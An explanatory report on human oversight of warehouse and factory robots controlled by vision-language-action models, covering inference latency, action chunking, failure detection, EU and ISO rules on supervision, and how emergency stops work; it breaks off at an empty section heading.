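# Human oversight of factory and warehouse robots controlled by vision-language-action models

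## How these robots are controlled, and what a person can do to oversee them

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot movements. Factory robots have traditionally repeated motions that an engineer programmed in advance. A VLA works out the motion from what the cameras show, so the same arm can pick up a shampoo bottle and then a bag of screws that nobody programmed it to handle. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) dates the breakthrough for VLAs to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a language model it had trained to produce robot actions directly. Three years later, Nomagic, a Warsaw maker of warehouse robots, said it was running a VLA in paying customers' live operations (Constantin, 2026, *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots*).

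*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes human oversight as supervision by at least one person, usually someone with the authority to influence what the system does. In a warehouse, that could be a worker packing boxes two metres from the arm, a technician who looks after a row of robot cells, or an operator in another building. How much any of them can do depends a good deal on how often the network receives new observations and what sits between its output and the motors.

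### One pick, from image to motor

A robot arm over a bin might receive the instruction "put the blue bottle in the tote". Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the specification sheet for one vision-language-action model, lists three inputs: text, images, and numbers that describe the robot's body, such as its joint positions. The model outputs more numbers, which specify the robot's actions. Engineers call the learned rule that turns the inputs into actions a policy.

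Most current VLAs output an action chunk, a short sequence of movements for the robot to carry out. Physical Intelligence's *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025) describes chunks of 50 actions, which cover one second. Every 20 milliseconds the robot takes the next action in the list, and a low-level controller drives the motors towards it. The arm descends and the gripper closes, and during the next chunk the arm carries the bottle to the tote.

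The safety controller is a separate, simpler computer that runs alongside the rest of the control system and can slow or stop the robot whatever the policy commands. An emergency stop button should act on this controller. Google DeepMind recommends this kind of layering for its own model, with low-level controllers to avoid collisions and limit force, and safety mechanisms specific to the hardware.

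### Why the model answers late

*Where Is VLA Inference Time Spent?* (Waseem and Hassan, 2026) divides an inference (one run of the model, from images to actions) into three stages. A vision encoder turns the images into a few hundred numerical tokens. A language model then processes those tokens together with the instruction; in the systems measured, this model has up to seven billion parameters. Finally, an action stage produces the movements.

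Some VLAs generate actions one token at a time, and the GPU has to read the language model's weights from memory again for each token. On an H100, a data-centre GPU, this reading alone takes about 3.7 ms per token for a seven-billion-parameter model. Before any optimisation, OpenVLA, which generates seven tokens for a single action, took 103.8 ms per inference, and LLaVA-VLA, which generates 37 tokens for five actions, took 483.6 ms. A robot that takes a new command 20 times a second allows 50 ms for each. Even a small model can be slow. SmolVLA's language model has only half a billion parameters, yet an inference took 208.3 ms and involved about 26,000 separate GPU operations. Optimisation helps, but unevenly. Waseem and Hassan found one technique that sped up a model on the H100 but slowed the same model down on a chip meant for robots.

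The simplest way to handle the delay is to keep the arm still while the model computes. *vla.cpp* (2026) describes a UR10e, an industrial arm, that worked this way on a cup-moving task. It carried out 25 actions in 1.25 seconds, then waited between 0.11 and 3.65 seconds for the next chunk of actions, depending on the software running the model.

To get rid of the pauses, the model has to compute the next chunk while the current one runs. If inference takes six control steps, the new chunk's first six actions describe moments that have already passed when it arrives, and the seventh may not fit what the arm is doing. The old chunk might be taking the gripper over an obstacle while the new one goes under it. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) introduced real-time chunking to address this problem. The algorithm freezes the six actions that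 will certainly run and makes the model fill in the rest so that it continues from them, much as image software fills a missing patch in a photograph. Later actions from the old chunk also influence the new one, with exponentially decreasing weight, so the model can still respond to the newer image.

Researchers tested real-time chunking on two-armed robots with six tasks, including striking a match to light a candle, plugging in an Ethernet cable and folding laundry. They ran 480 episodes over 28 hours of robot time, some with 100 or 200 ms of artificial delay. Real-time chunking completed tasks at total delays above 300 ms with no loss of throughput (the share of a task completed, divided by the time taken), while the robot that paused between chunks got steadily slower as the delay grew. At the added delays, a rival method that averages overlapping chunks made the arms oscillate violently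 enough to trigger the robot's automatic protective stop.

A later version from the same company, described in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025), removes the extra computation when the robot runs by simulating random delays of up to 200 ms during training. On box building and espresso making, the average delay fell from 135 to 108 ms, while success and speed stayed about the same.

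Other models probably do not tolerate delay as well. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) compared the methods in simulation, using SmolVLA. With a delay of 20 control steps, success fell from roughly 75% to 20% under the original real-time chunking, and to between 25% and 33% under the training-time version. With a different method, in which a small extra network corrects each action using the latest image, success was about 58%. Twenty steps is a long delay, but a slow cloud connection can cause one more than half that long. For a robot that takes 50 commands a second, Agouzoul gives a delay of 13 steps over a 4G link to a distant server, compared with two steps when the computer is on board.

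### Acting on an old picture

Real-time chunking makes the motion smooth, but the image the motion is based on is just as old. The timeline below uses Physical Intelligence's figure for a stationary robot, 108 ms from image to chunk, rounded up to six control steps of 20 ms. It assumes the model starts on a new chunk every 25 steps. In this example, a worker's sleeve knocks the bottle sideways shortly after the model receives an image.

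| Time | What happens | Image that governs the arm's motion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The model receives image A and starts computing | An earlier image |
| 20 ms | The bottle moves | An earlier image |
| 120 ms | The chunk based on A takes over | A, which shows the bottle in its old place |
| 500 ms | The model receives image B, which shows the bottle's new place | A, now half a second old |
| 620 ms | The chunk based on B takes over | B |

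For 600 ms, the arm moves smoothly based on a scene that has since changed. The longest possible gap between a camera image and the movement based on it is the interval between inferences plus the delay of one inference, here 500 + 120 = 620 ms. Running the model as often as possible would cut that to 240 ms. Real hardware adds to the gap. Chef Robotics' *Latency-Aware Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports differences of 5 to 30 ms between cameras that supposedly captured the same instant, and a mechanical lag of about 67 ms between command and movement while people were recording training data.

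Stale observations do more harm when something in the scene is moving. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines observation staleness as the average time between capturing an image and executing an action based on it, and tests its effects in simulation with moving targets. With almost motionless targets, 200 ms of delay changed success by only a few percentage points. With a plate moving at 0.1 metres per second, 100 ms of delay cut success at setting a bowl on it from 71.5% to 40.5%. Success at picking up a moving bowl fell less, from 86.5% to 74.0%. The good results for real-time chunking came from tasks with laundry and cables, which mostly lie still until the robot touches them, so they are weak evidence of how it would perform at a conveyor belt, and weaker still for a bin that a person is also reaching into.

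A person nearby can see that an arm is waiting if it pauses before each chunk of actions, but can't tell how old its information is if it never pauses. A spoken correction ("no, the other bottle") has to wait for the model's next inference, while a stop through the safety controller does not.

### Why a learned policy is harder to watch

With a conventionally programmed robot, an engineer can state where the gripper should be at any instant, so a fairly simple program can detect faults by checking for departures from that path. A VLA provides no such path for comparison. The models that Black and colleagues worked with generate each chunk of actions by refining random noise, so the same scene can lead to different movements. Physical Intelligence notes that a new chunk often differs substantially from the one it replaces, sometimes because the image has changed and sometimes because the model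 has sampled another workable strategy. A worker who sees the arm change direction therefore learns very little about whether something has gone wrong.

A failing robot can also look as if it is working normally. *FailureSpot* (2026) describes robots that repeat a grasp again and again without success, and robots that keep making large movements that do not advance the task. Someone who glances up from another job cannot tell the first missed grasp from the fifth, and the first is no reason to intervene, because good policies often retry. Other failures become visible only at the end of a task. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a bell-pressing task in which all 24 failures ended with the arm short of the bell. Every failure in the UR10e's 80 trials came at the moment of release, after the arm had picked up the cup and carried it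 to the right place. Researchers have built runtime monitors, software that raises an alarm when a policy seems to be failing, partly because people cannot be expected to catch such failures by eye.

An operator can load one set of weights into every robot on a site, and those robots will share its weaknesses. Programmed robots share their code too, but an engineer who finds the faulty line can usually work out which conditions trigger the fault, and nobody can do that by reading several billion weights. The failures can be very specific. In the same work on internal features, a robot failed 14 of 22 attempts with a cup, and all 14 failures came from one arrangement of the objects. If a supplier's new packaging creates such an arrangement in thirty bins on the same morning, thirty robots may start failing together, when their supervisor expected occasional, unrelated faults. Sharing weights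 also has an advantage, because once someone understands a fault on one robot, they know the others may have it too.

*When "No Worries" Went Wrong* (2026) points out that a fast VLA can be observed if its designers expose its planned actions, its predictions or the results of safety checks. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of design practice, advises builders to add a separate planning model above the VLA when people need to read the robot's subtasks or correct it while it works. A screen that reads "picking up the green bottle" would let a worker catch the wrong choice of item in time, but it wouldn't show whether the robot had a weak grip on the right one.

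### Five things a person might be doing

"Human in the loop" covers several different jobs, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that each involves different information, delay and workload. For a picking robot, it helps to distinguish five of these jobs.

A person can approve a task before the arm moves by reading the instruction or plan and accepting or rejecting it. This works for a task such as "empty this pallet into those totes", but a person cannot approve every chunk of motion, because at two chunks a second an eight-hour shift contains 57,600 of them. Even task approval tends to become rubber-stamping as the volume rises, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns. It makes more sense to require approval where a mistake is hard to undo. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) suggests requiring it just before an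 irreversible contact, or in a situation that the policy's training did not cover.

Watching means following the robot, directly or on a screen, to notice when something is wrong. Watching alone doesn't change what the robot does, so a site with excellent cameras can still lack a working way to intervene. This is one reason *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring and intervention as separate flows of information.

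A worker needs to understand very little to stop the robot. For example, they need to know that the arm shouldn't be heading for the shelf, but not why it is. However, a stop reduces production, and its effect on the arm and anything in the gripper depends on the kind of stop the engineers chose.

Correcting a robot is much harder than stopping it, because the person has to know what went wrong and how to fix it. A bad correction can leave things worse than stopping the robot would have. A worker may give the robot a new instruction or reach in and straighten a bottle. An operator elsewhere may take over the arm's movements directly (teleoperation), or give advice or approval while the robot keeps control of its own movements (remote assistance).

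Reviewing video and logs afterwards is the only oversight task without time pressure. It can't undo a crushed parcel or an injured hand, but it may help prevent similar harm by other robots running the same model weights.

Companies' figures often combine these jobs. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* argues for recording them separately, because one intervention can otherwise count as a safety measure, training data and evidence of autonomy at once. Nomagic, for example, says its VLA roughly halved the interventions that its robots caused, which Constantin describes as robots stalling for human help. That is a useful measure of how often people had to correct a stuck robot, but it doesn't show how often a robot did the wrong thing without stalling, or whether anyone was watching when it did.

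### When a person's oversight is effective

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person is effective in the role if and only if four conditions hold. The person has causal power, meaning the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. They have epistemic access, meaning sufficient knowledge of the situation and of what would help. They have self-control, so they can decide on an action and carry it through. And their intentions fit the role. On this account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility.

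For a worker who packs boxes beside a picking arm, causal power starts with a working stop button within reach. Sterz and colleagues call a broken button a pseudo-option, and they say the same of a workplace that ignores the person's actions by default. They distinguish this from an option that is real but unattractive, such as halting a whole production line. A worker who can stop the arm still has causal power, even if doing so would infuriate a supervisor. A voice command that the policy follows only some of the time is a doubtful case and should not be counted as a means of stopping the arm.

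For epistemic access, meaning enough understanding of the situation to oversee the robot, a worker needs to know more about the work cell than about neural networks. This includes which item the arm should be picking, how many retries are normal, and whether the gripper will drop its load if the power goes out. A worker who doesn't know whether the load will drop may reasonably hesitate to press the stop button while the arm is holding a heavy box.

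An overseer's self-control depends largely on how the job is designed. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, work so dull that a normal mind wanders. The packer has the opposite problem, because their own job occupies their eyes and hands. Most workers want nobody hurt, but they may also want to meet a quota, which every stop makes harder, or to avoid writing a report after every stop. Sterz and colleagues note that people who must file a report after an override may hold back if they believe they would have no good explanation for it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that design cannot remove conflicting interests, but that a job people find meaningful makes good intentions more likely.

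If the packer had no working button, or no way to know that the arm was failing, then on this account they were not responsible for the accident, whatever their job description said. People seem to judge their own part in a similar way. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports that, in a simulated oversight task, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash than those who had one. The experiment doesn't show whether participants would have prevented the crash.

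Sterz and colleagues say that time pressure weakens two of the four conditions, but they don't list time as a condition of its own. A person may have too few seconds to understand a warning, or an option may exist so briefly that nobody can use it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which deals with much larger risks, lists time to assess the evidence as a separate requirement, alongside evidence, authority and the means to change the outcome. Listing time separately seems right for robots, because an inspector can check the button, the training and the pay scheme while the robot stands still, and find them all in order even if the robot moves too fast for the person beside it to respond.

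The available time also has a definite size. Intervention latency is the time from the start of a fault until a person's action has changed what the robot does, and oversight can prevent a harm only if

time until the fault shows + time to notice and decide + time to reach the control + time for the robot to respond < time until the harm.

If a gripper moving at half a metre per second is 20 centimetres from a person's hand, it will reach the hand in 0.4 seconds. A worker has to react and the gripper has to stop within that time. If a robot puts a parcel in the wrong tote and the parcel leaves on a truck in ten minutes, the same worker with the same button has more than a thousand times as long. Sterz and colleagues illustrate self-control with someone who reflexively slams the stop button when a factory robot is "just milliseconds away" from severely injuring a colleague. This may illustrate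 a free decision, but it fails as an example of oversight that reduces risk, because no one can move a hand to a button in milliseconds.

Lack of knowledge or attention more often limits a person's ability to approve and review a robot's actions, while lack of time usually limits their ability to stop or correct a moving arm. Better training or motivation can shorten only the time the person takes to respond. If the remaining delay before the arm stops or changes course is already longer than the time until harm, protection has to come from the safety controller, a slower arm or more distance.

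## What law and safety standards require of the supervisor

Most rules about supervising a robot apply to the company that builds it, not the person who watches it. The two most relevant laws are the European Union's AI Act and its *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers artificial intelligence in general and includes an article on human oversight. The Machinery Regulation covers the design of machines and, from 20 January 2027, replaces an older directive. In July 2026 the EU changed how the two laws fit together, so the oversight article no longer applies directly to AI that is high-risk because of its role in a machine. But the European Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery rules, so the article still shows what robot makers should expect.

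### Article 14 of the AI Act

According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers (broadly, the companies that develop an AI system or sell it under their own name) must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The provider can build the oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the customer to carry out. Either way, the overseer must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

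- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

A safe state is the condition a robot must reach after a stop so that it no longer endangers anyone. For an arm bolted to the floor, that may mean staying still. A walking robot that loses power can fall on someone, so its safe state may be sitting down.

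For robots, being able to stop the machine matters most, because nobody has time to interpret and override each movement a VLA produces. Interpreting and overriding outputs makes sense for software that advises a person, such as a program that scores loan applications, because the person can read the score, doubt it and set it aside.

Of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, Article 14 covers causal power and most of epistemic access, but not time. It sets no limit on how long a stop may take or how many robots one person may oversee, and no minimum share of faults that the overseer should catch. An inspector can check that pressing the button halts the arm. But if the overseer needs three seconds to notice a fault that does its damage in one, the inspector's only basis for objecting is the word "effectively" in Article 14.

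The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using the system at work. If a deployer has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use. An inspector could check some of this from paperwork, such as training records or a written rule on who may halt the line, but it is much harder to check whether a packer feels free to halt it during a busy shift.

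### Which robots count as high-risk

AI in a machine counts as high-risk only if it meets two conditions, according to the European Commission's *Article 6* page. The AI must be a safety component of a regulated product or be such a product itself, and the product must require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks it before sale.

A component can qualify as a safety component because its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or because its failure would endanger people or property. A VLA that picks bottles is there to automate work, so only the danger from its failure could make it a safety component. Whether it does depends on what surrounds the arm. A wild swing in a fenced cell would break a bottle, but it could break the wrist of a packer working beside the arm with no other protection. The European Commission's *Draft Commission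 guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give a similar example of software that tunes the flame in a gas appliance for efficiency. The software has no safety purpose, but it is still a safety component if its failure could lead to carbon monoxide or an explosion.

The second condition excludes more robots. The Machinery Regulation lists machinery categories that need special assessment procedures, and ordinary industrial robots are not among them. The list does include devices that detect people, and machine-learning systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions. The draft guidelines give the example of a computer vision system that detects a person in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop or slows the robot.

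A robot's small person-detecting network could therefore be high-risk even though its VLA, with billions of parameters, is not. This makes some sense, since the packer's safety depends on the detector. But requiring the detector to be easy to oversee does little to help a supervisor notice that the VLA is failing. If a manufacturer relied on the VLA to keep the arm away from people, the VLA would be performing a safety function and would probably be high-risk too.

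The Machinery Regulation's definitions don't include "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025), in a blog post for industry, argues that the term covers even a network whose weights no longer change, because behaviour that evolved in training appears in operation. The regulation gives some support to a narrower reading, in which the term covers only systems whose behaviour changes after sale. It requires manufacturers to assess hazards that may arise over the machine's lifecycle from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour, which seems to mean change after sale. On this reading, a manufacturer could avoid the machine-learning categories by freezing the weights, although a person detector would still be on the list as a protective device.

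The European Commission's guidelines may not settle these questions soon. According to the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page, consultation on the draft was due to close on 23 July 2026. The EU published its amended definition of a safety component the next day.

### What the omnibus changed for machinery

The new definition came in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The same law moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, a list of product laws, to avoid overlap between the Act and the machinery regulation. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to high-risk AI in Section B products. These include the classification rule but not Articles 14 and 26. KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, describes the machinery amendment in *Digital Omnibus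 on AI* as a short-notice proposal that remained contentious for a long time.

*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces lawmakers' instruction to the Commission that new requirements under the Machinery Regulation must apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's design requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that the real effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

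That instruction omits Article 26. Manufacturers will have to build high-risk machinery that someone can oversee, but the omnibus does not require the Commission to make warehouses assign a competent person with authority to oversee it. Other EU law partly fills this gap. For example, employers must already train workers adequately on the equipment they use, but that duty does not require them to appoint an overseer.

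Articles 14 and 26 can still apply at a robot site because the AI Act classes monitoring and evaluating workers' performance as a high-risk use. If a company used a robot's cameras to rate how fast packers work, the rating system would fall under both articles from 2 December 2027. The law would then require human oversight of the rating system, but not necessarily of the robot itself.

### The supervisory function for mobile robots

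The Machinery Regulation sets more concrete duties for autonomous mobile machinery, meaning mobile machines that can travel, work and ensure their own essential safety functions without an operator's constant involvement. A cart that carries totes between aisles or a wheeled or walking robot with arms would qualify. The duties apply whether or not the AI is high-risk, but they do not cover an arm fixed to the floor.

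Such a machine must have a supervisory function "where relevant". The regulation defines this function as remote, non-permanent surveillance through a device that receives information or alerts and can give limited orders. The supervisor must have a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning. The machine must also alert the supervisor to any unforeseen or dangerous situation, present or impending, that requires intervention. The supervisor may stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

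Because the surveillance is non-permanent, the supervisor may look away, and the machine must alert them when their attention is needed. The control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even while the supervisor is giving orders. The machine must also work in an enclosed, protected zone or detect people and obstacles nearby, or do both if the risk assessment requires it. Elsewhere, the regulation requires designers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration" and to use emergency stops only as a backup to other safeguards. A manufacturer that relied on someone constantly watching a screen to keep people safe would breach both rules.

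The list of permitted actions does not include correcting the robot, so a supervisor who sees the gripper closing on the wrong bottle may stop the robot but may not use the supervisory function to steer the gripper. Full teleoperation seems to fall under the separate rules for remote-controlled machinery, which must stop automatically if the driver loses control or if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. Remote assistance is less clear. If an operator clicks on the right bottle and the policy then performs the grasp, a manufacturer could call the click a new task instruction, while an inspector could call it a forbidden order.

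The supervisory function must allow its actions only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through cameras, and the protective devices are working. This makes sense for a restart, but read literally, it also applies to the stop, which looks like a drafting mistake. A supervisor whose video feed has frozen would lose the remote stop when they might need it.

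An inspector could check some of these duties in an afternoon, while others would need a figure that the regulation doesn't provide:

| Duty | Possible check | What the regulation leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The machine cannot operate without an active supervisory function | Switch the function off | How quickly the machine must stop |
| The supervisor can only stop it, start it or move it to safety | Try to send other orders | Whether advice to the policy counts as an order |
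| The supervisor has a complete and accurate view | Compare the screen with the floor | How old the picture may be, and how many machines may share a screen |
| The machine alerts the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations | Stage some dangerous situations | Which situations, how many it may miss, and how much warning it must give |

For an arm fixed to the floor, the supervisor can rely only on the regulation's general rules. Each workstation needs a stop control, and losing the network connection must not create a hazard. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its "defined task and movement space" and, where relevant, communicate what it is going to do and why. A safety controller can enforce the limits on movement, but it is much less clear how to enforce a defined task on a model designed to accept new instructions.

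### Robot standards and the gap for walking robots

Manufacturers usually show that they meet such requirements by following technical standards. These are voluntary, but under EU law a product that complies with an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers its integration into a work cell. The new edition also includes earlier guidance on robots that share a space with people, including limits on contact force.

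ISO 10218 is more specific than either EU regulation about what a person has time to do. When someone works inside the cell in the reduced-speed manual mode, the robot may move no faster than 250 millimetres per second, and the person holds a switch that stops it if they let go or clench their hand. The speed limit is meant to give the person time to step back or stop the robot. At that speed, a gripper 20 centimetres from a hand takes 0.8 seconds to reach it. In automatic mode, which a VLA would normally run in, the standard relies on fences, sensors and safety functions, and doesn't set a reaction time for a supervisor.

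Existing standards do not fully cover walking robots in industrial settings. BSI, the British standards body, described the gaps in a notice proposing a new standard. ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that have to balance actively, and ISO 13482 does not address robots in industrial settings. IEEE (2025), an engineering association, found that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed or stable when standing still. This matters to the supervisor because cutting the power does not make a two-legged robot safe.

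The planned remedy is ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced. In mid-2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, an early stage when national experts comment before any wider vote. Novanta, a component maker in the working group, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. Publication would therefore come around mid-2028, roughly 18 months after the Machinery Regulation starts to apply. The German standards body DIN lists a parallel European project, *prEN ISO 25785-1*, that began in January 2026. Until the work is finished, humanoid makers have to show that their robots meet the law's requirements without a dedicated standard to follow.

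The draft excludes robots whose travel speed and direction are solely under a person's control, so it would not cover a humanoid that an operator always steers from a distance. It also leaves the integration of robots into a workplace to a future Part 2, where one would expect rules on how a site arranges supervision.

ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on AI and functional safety, covers how to show that AI is dependable enough to perform a safety function, such as detecting a person and stopping the arm. It was still in draft in 2025, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. It builds on a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which sorts uses of AI by their relation to the safety function, from AI that makes decisions within that function to AI that engineers have separated well enough that its faults cannot affect safety. A VLA whose every command passes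 through an independent safety controller is close to the second case, so its maker has much less to prove. This gives manufacturers a good reason to use a separate safety controller, but it has little bearing on whether a person could supervise the VLA.

### The United States and China

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces federal workplace safety law in the United States, has no standard specifically for robots. It relies on general rules, such as those on machine guarding and on isolating a machine's power before maintenance, and on the general duty clause of the 1970 Occupational Safety and Health Act. The clause requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To prove a violation, OSHA must show, among other things, that there was a feasible way to reduce the hazard. It can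 use voluntary standards, such as the American version of ISO 10218, to help show this. An employer might appoint a robot supervisor to help address a hazard, but no federal rule describes the job.

OSHA does set numerical limits for some older machines. Its rule for mechanical power presses requires a minimum distance between a light curtain (or similar sensor) and the point where the press closes. That distance is 63 inches per second, the assumed speed of a hand, multiplied by the press's stopping time. If a press takes a quarter of a second to stop, the sensor must be almost 16 inches (40 centimetres) away. Measuring the stopping time and the distance shows whether the employer complies.

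In 2026, a standards committee under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a framework for humanoid robots and embodied intelligence. One of its six parts covers safety and ethics. The framework is a plan for which standards to write, so it does not yet give a humanoid's supervisor any specific duties.

### Whether a duty to oversee does any good

Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy, argues that oversight requirements can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 policies and compared them with research on how people use algorithmic advice. The research suggested that people could not do what the policies expected of them, because they followed bad recommendations and overrode good ones. Green concluded that the policies created a false sense of security, made it easier to justify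 using faulty algorithms, and shifted responsibility from the agencies and vendors that chose and built the systems to the front-line staff who used them.

Officials use the algorithms Green studied to help make decisions such as whether to release a defendant before trial. Stopping a robot takes less understanding than that decision, but a packer may have only half a second to act, while a judge can consider a risk score for several minutes. Naming that packer as the robot arm's supervisor makes nobody safer, but it lets the company blame the packer for accidents.

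The best reply to Green's criticism is that it applies to vague duties, not to those with a measurable standard. Suppose a manufacturer had to show that supervisors could stop an unexpected movement before it reached a person. If they were too slow, the manufacturer would have to change the robot or the layout around it. Naming a supervisor on a form would not be enough, and responsibility would stay with the company that can change the design. The 250-millimetre-per-second speed limit and the power press rule already work this way, because both base the machine's requirements on what a human body can do.

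Green's own proposal is similar. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and provide evidence that the planned form of oversight works, and the public could then review the decision. Both sides would reject a supervisor whose abilities nobody had tested, but they could still disagree about whether a test can measure those abilities. A technician can test a press brake repeatedly and get about the same stopping time throughout a shift, whereas a supervisor who knows a test is coming may do far better than the same person six hours into a quiet night. A badly designed numerical standard could therefore create the same false security as a vague one.

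For now, Green's criticism fits the European rules better than the reply does. Article 14 has no performance threshold, and the supervisory function has no time limit. The Commission has until August 2028 to put new AI requirements for machinery into effect, and it could include figures, but its instructions don't require it to. These texts set out a company's obligations, and a robot can meet every requirement described here without anyone having timed its supervisor. Only measurements of people and machines can show whether the supervisor would stop the arm in time.

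## Engineering analysis of how a robot is stopped

The machine's share of intervention latency is the time from when a worker presses a button, or a sensor detects someone, until the robot stops moving. Engineers can calculate this time in advance and check it on the finished cell because, in a conventional cell, the stop signal follows a short, fixed path through simple parts.

### From the button to the brakes

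An emergency stop button normally holds two electrical contacts closed, and pressing it forces both open. When the current stops in either circuit, the safety controller stops the robot, so a cut cable has the same effect as a pressed button. If only one contact opens, the controller also blocks a restart until someone has repaired the fault.

The controller acts on the motor drives, the power electronics that feed each joint. Depending on the design, it either disables the drives' ability to produce torque immediately or does so after they have braked the joints. Springs then clamp a brake onto each joint. An electric current holds these brakes open during normal operation, so they also close in a power cut.

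Sensors that detect people feed into the same safety controller. One of the simplest is a pressure mat on the floor around the arm. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* calls for mats that detect a 30-kilogram weight on a disc eight centimetres across and respond within 100 milliseconds. Some newer robots send stop signals over a data network instead of dedicated wires. The receiver checks each message for corruption and triggers a stop if a message is late or missing.

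The VLA plays no part in the stop. It may keep producing action chunks for a moment afterwards, but the drives no longer carry them out. If the stop signal had to pass through the model, perhaps as a raised hand in the camera image, it could wait up to 620 ms, as in the earlier example of the moving bottle, and the model might then fail to stop the robot. The fault that makes the stop necessary may also be in the model itself. Engineers can't list the ways a network with billions of parameters might fail and estimate how often each will happen, as they can for a relay.

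### Three categories of stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the power. In a category 0 stop, the motors lose power at once, and friction and the brakes bring the machine to rest. This works even if the motion-control software has crashed, but the joints may come to rest at slightly different moments, so the gripper can swing off its path. In a category 1 stop, the motors bring the machine to rest under power and then lose power. A category 2 stop slows the machine in the same way but leaves the power on.

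| Category | Power to the motors | Arm bolted to the floor | Two-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off at once | Brakes clamp the joints | Falls, unless it is already sitting |
| 1 | On while slowing, then off | Slows down, then the brakes hold it | Has to reach a stable posture before the power goes off |
| 2 | Stays on | Motors hold it in place | Stands still and keeps balancing |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, so that the motors have no power when it ends. After a category 2 stop, the safety controller has to keep checking that the robot is stationary and cut the power if it moves.

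### Emergency stops, protective stops and the enabling switch

A person triggers an emergency stop, while the safety system triggers a protective stop automatically. Microsoft's guide requires every robot system to have both, with the emergency stop independent of the protective stop. Both must also halt other hazards in the cell and where cells meet. If the arm stopped and the conveyor beside it kept running, totes would pile up against the gripper.

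In a busy warehouse, protective stops may happen dozens of times in a shift, whenever someone walks too close. They are often category 2, so that the arm can resume as soon as the person leaves. Emergency stops should be rare. The button stays down once pressed, and the robot can't move again until someone releases it by hand.

A technician who has to work inside the cell while the robot has power, to teach it a position or find out why it keeps jamming, carries a third device called an enabling switch. This is a spring-loaded trigger with three positions, usually on the back of a handheld control. The robot can move only while the technician holds the trigger in the middle position. Letting go or squeezing hard stops it, because a frightened person may do either. The design also has to prevent the robot from restarting when the hand relaxes after a hard squeeze and the trigger passes back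 through the middle.

*Industrial robots*, a guide from the German accident insurers (DGUV), allows only skilled staff to use the manual modes and calls for a lockable switch to select them. To use the high-speed manual mode, the technician must also press another button, and the permission lapses if they don't use the enabling switch for some time.

The enabling switch removes two of the delays that make up intervention latency. The person holding it is the one in danger, so they are likely to be paying attention, and their hand is already on the control. It doesn't suit a packer, who needs both hands for the boxes.

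### Why the emergency stop comes last

ISO 12100, the general standard on machine safety, sets an order for reducing risk. Designers should first remove the hazard, for example by using a weaker motor, then add guards and protective devices, and finally warn people about any remaining danger. A draft revision from ISO lists "complementary risk reduction measures" separately from guards and protective devices. Emergency stops are complementary measures, and the Machinery Regulation likewise treats them as a backup.

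A fence or a light curtain works whether or not anyone is paying attention, but an emergency stop does nothing until a person has seen the danger, understood it and reached the button. By then the injury may already have happened. If a designer relied on the button as the main protection, the cell's safety would depend on the least attentive person near it. The button is for dangers nobody foresaw, and for limiting the damage from an accident that has already begun.

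### How often the stop itself may fail

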